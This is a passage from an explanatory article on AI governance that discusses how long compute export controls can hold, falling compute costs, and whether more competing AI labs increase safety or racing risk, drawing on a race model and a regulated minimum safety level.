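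Researchers also disagree about how long the advantage will last. Ansari thinks control over chip production may weaken in about the time it would take to develop and install meters. China is building its own supply chain, and each tightening of export controls gives it more reason to hurry. Training a model to a given capability also takes less compute each year. If software efficiency tripled annually, a job that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 370 in three years. By the US government's measure of chip speed, the 72 GPUs in a single Vera Rubin rack can replace more H100s than that.

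Sastry and colleagues are less worried about the frontier. If more compute continues to produce better models, the most capable ones will still need huge data centres that governments can find. Compute controls could then delay each new danger at the frontier for a few years, giving governments and companies time to prepare defences. The controls could not permanently keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach.

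### Would more competitors mean more safety or more racing?

People who worry about corporate power usually want more competitors, so that customers and governments can turn elsewhere if one lab behaves badly. A rival can also expose a company's mistakes or, as Anthropic has done, support laws that other firms oppose. People who worry about racing fear that every new competitor makes the others less willing to wait. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues mostly supports this fear, though extra rivals reduce the risk in some versions of the model.

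An enforceable minimum standard would make this conflict less severe. In the version of the model where nobody knows any team's capability, five bitter rivals choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster (with µ = 2 and e = 1). If a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.9, every team would choose exactly that, and the risk would fall to 10%. Adding more teams would not raise the risk, because no team could gain an advantage by taking fewer precautions. But regulators can't yet measure a lab's safety level that precisely, and they would have to inspect each new lab.
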